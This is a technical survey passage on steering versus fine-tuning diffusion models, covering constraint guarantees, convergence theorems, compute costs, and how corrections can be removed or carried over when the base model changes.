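Diffusion models can generate a robot's planned path the same way they generate an image, and steering can keep the path away from obstacles. If h is the probability that the base model's finished path meets the constraint, exact guidance always produces a path that meets it. *Training-Free Guided Diffusion for Planning*, a 2026 conference paper, bounds the difference between ideal and approximate guidance and derives a probability of meeting the constraint. Its tests cover robot navigation, including plans that follow language instructions.

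The formula for errors in the drift shows how such a guarantee can work. Let u be the exact control, û the estimated one, and

D = ½ E_exact[ ∫ |û − u|² dt ]

where the average is over paths from the exact process. If both processes have the same starting point and noise, D is the KL divergence of the exact path distribution from the estimated one. By the data-processing rule, the estimated process meets the constraint with probability at least exp(−D). That is 98% for D = 0.02 but only 37% for D = 1. The developer can't measure D directly, because doing so requires exact guidance.

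A finite penalty for violations gives no such guarantee, even when the guidance is exact. Suppose 10% of the base model's paths hit an obstacle, and a safe path earns a reward of 1. With β = 0.1, tilting reduces collisions to about 5 in a million. But if the paths that collide also earn 1 for reaching the goal sooner, the rewards cancel and the rate is 10% again. *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025), which is about robots in space, makes this objection to penalties and recommends projection instead. Before each denoising step, the program checks the next action and, if it is unsafe, moves it to a nearby safe one. Projection works only if the developer has described the safe set correctly, and it changes the distribution in ways that tilting doesn't.

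*DiRecT* (2026), another planning method, imposes the constraint only on the finished path and otherwise stays close to the learned process. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) splits a long path into segments and proves that this gives an exponentially tighter bound on the probability of exceeding a local safety margin. Both report better results than earlier diffusion planners.

### Does fine-tuning converge?

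For fine-tuning, the main question is whether training reaches the optimum. *Stochastic Control for Fine-tuning Diffusion Models* (Han, Razaviyayn and Xu, 2024) proves that one algorithm converges to it at a linear rate, meaning that each round multiplies the remaining error by a constant factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold.

The algorithm works backwards from the last denoising step. At each step, let m be the mean of the base model's next image, σ² the variance of the noise added in that step, and V the value function one step later. The algorithm starts with no correction and repeatedly updates the shift d of the mean:

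new d = (σ²/β) E[ ∇V(m + d + σξ) ]

where ξ is standard normal noise. The optimal shift is the one that this update leaves unchanged. If the gradient of V changes by at most L per unit of distance, each update multiplies the error by at most σ²L/β. The theorem therefore requires β to be large enough to keep this factor below 1.

A one-dimensional case shows why. Let V(x) = −(x − y)²/2, with y one unit above m, so L = 1. If σ²/β = 0.5, the successive shifts (0.5, 0.25, 0.375, ...) approach the correct value of 1/3. If σ²/β = 2, the correct shift is 2/3, but the updates (2, −2, 6, ...) diverge. Both cases have an optimum, but the algorithm finds it only when the penalty is strong enough.

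Small denoising steps help by making σ² small, but the proof bounds L by working backwards from the reward, and the bound can grow at every step. If it grew by 10% per step, it would be 117 times as large after fifty steps, and the earliest denoising steps would need a correspondingly larger β. The theorem allows β to differ between steps, but then the optimum is generally not the tilted distribution.

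The other assumptions are also far from ordinary training:

- The developer knows the reward function exactly, and both it and the base model's score are smooth. A checker that returns 0 or 1 doesn't qualify.
- The algorithm computes exact averages over the noise, instead of estimating them from samples.
- It updates the correction separately at every possible image, with no neural network to restrict it.

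Han, Razaviyayn and Xu also outline a version with a limited number of adjustable parameters, in which the correction is a weighted sum of fixed functions. They assume that the exact optimum has this form and conjecture a linear rate. Neither result covers a large neural network trained on random samples.

Training on the model's own outputs also makes stability harder to analyse, because the training data change whenever the control changes (*Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, 2026). Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that Adjoint Matching has only one critical point. This rules out false optima for an unrestricted control, but it doesn't establish how fast a network reaches the true one. For large models, the evidence that fine-tuning has converged comes from measurements.

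### Paying per output or paying once

Steering can add little overhead to each output. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) measured an overhead of 5% to 6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 27% on Stable Diffusion.

If fine-tuning takes as much computation as generating a million images, steering with a 27% overhead uses less in total for the first 3.7 million images. With a 5% overhead, it uses less for the first 20 million. These figures leave out the computation needed to train the value network, which counts toward steering's total. A developer can start with steering and use distillation to move the correction into the weights once demand is high enough.

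### Changing the reward or the temperature

Steering toward a new reward requires no training if it uses fresh rollouts. Otherwise, it requires training only a new value network. Einbinder and colleagues note that fine-tuning has to be repeated whenever the objective changes.

One value network can serve every temperature when rewards are 0 or 1, but for other rewards the exact h-function at one temperature doesn't determine the h-function at another. A developer can adjust the strength of a fine-tuned model without retraining by running it alongside the base model and raising the ratio of their next-token probabilities to a power, but the result is only approximate. In the two-token example, squaring the ratio for the β = 1 model gives AB a probability of 0.72, while the tilted distribution at β = 0.5 gives it 0.80.

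Separate corrections also make it easier to combine requirements. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations* trains one estimator per constraint and adds the gradients of their logarithms. The sum is exact if meeting one constraint is independent of meeting the others, given the current noisy image. When constraints overlap, the sum can steer too strongly. For example, entering the same constraint twice doubles its guidance.

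### Who can remove the correction

Because steering doesn't change the weights, whoever runs the sampling program can turn it off and get the base model back exactly. A company that serves the model from its own computers can therefore easily undo a faulty correction or apply different corrections to different customers. Users who can only send prompts can't turn steering off, but if the company releases the weights, anyone who downloads them can sample from the model without the value estimate.

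Fine-tuning puts the correction into the weights, so it applies in ordinary use of a released model. The protection isn't permanent, because users can run the original base model if it is public, and anyone with the fine-tuned weights can train them further. Einbinder and colleagues list damage to earlier alignment among the risks of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is still the more sensible of the two approaches for a safety measure on downloadable weights, but this is an engineering judgement. None of the theorems measures how much effort it would take to remove the correction.

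### Unfamiliar prompts

The equality between steering and fine-tuning holds separately for each prompt, including prompts nobody has tried, and an exact h-function exists for every prompt. But a value network and a fine-tuned generator both have to extrapolate from their training prompts, and they may do so differently. No theorem discussed here establishes which will extrapolate better.

Botta and colleagues expect a verifier's accuracy to depend on how unfamiliar the prefix is, and their experiments suggest that unfamiliar prefixes also cause the generator to make mistakes. Fresh rollouts avoid extrapolation by the value network, but they still rely on the reward model. Huang and colleagues' bound uses the reward error on the given prompt, and a low average error on the training prompts doesn't guarantee a low error on a new prompt.

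Calibration has the same limitation. A threshold set on ordinary questions carries no guarantee for prompts written to get past the filter, because the responses to those prompts come from a different population.

### When the base model changes

The h-function is an average over the base model's completions, so it is specific to that model. Suppose an update to the two-token model raises the probability that B follows A from 20% to 50%. The correct h(A) then rises from 2 to 3.5. A program that still uses the old h(A) to choose the first token, but uses the true reward to choose the last, writes AB 57% of the time instead of the correct 67%.

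If the update changes the probability of every completion by a factor of at most 1 + ε, then h also changes by at most that factor. This guarantee weakens quickly as completions get longer, since a 1% change at each of 100 tokens can change a completion's probability by a factor of 2.7.

Einbinder and colleagues' value network reads the base model's internal states, so an update that rearranges those states can make the network useless even if the model writes exactly the same text. A value network that reads the text itself is more likely to keep working after an update, although the developer would still need to check it against fresh rollouts from the new model. Fine-tuning is no easier to carry over to a new base model, since it requires a new training run.
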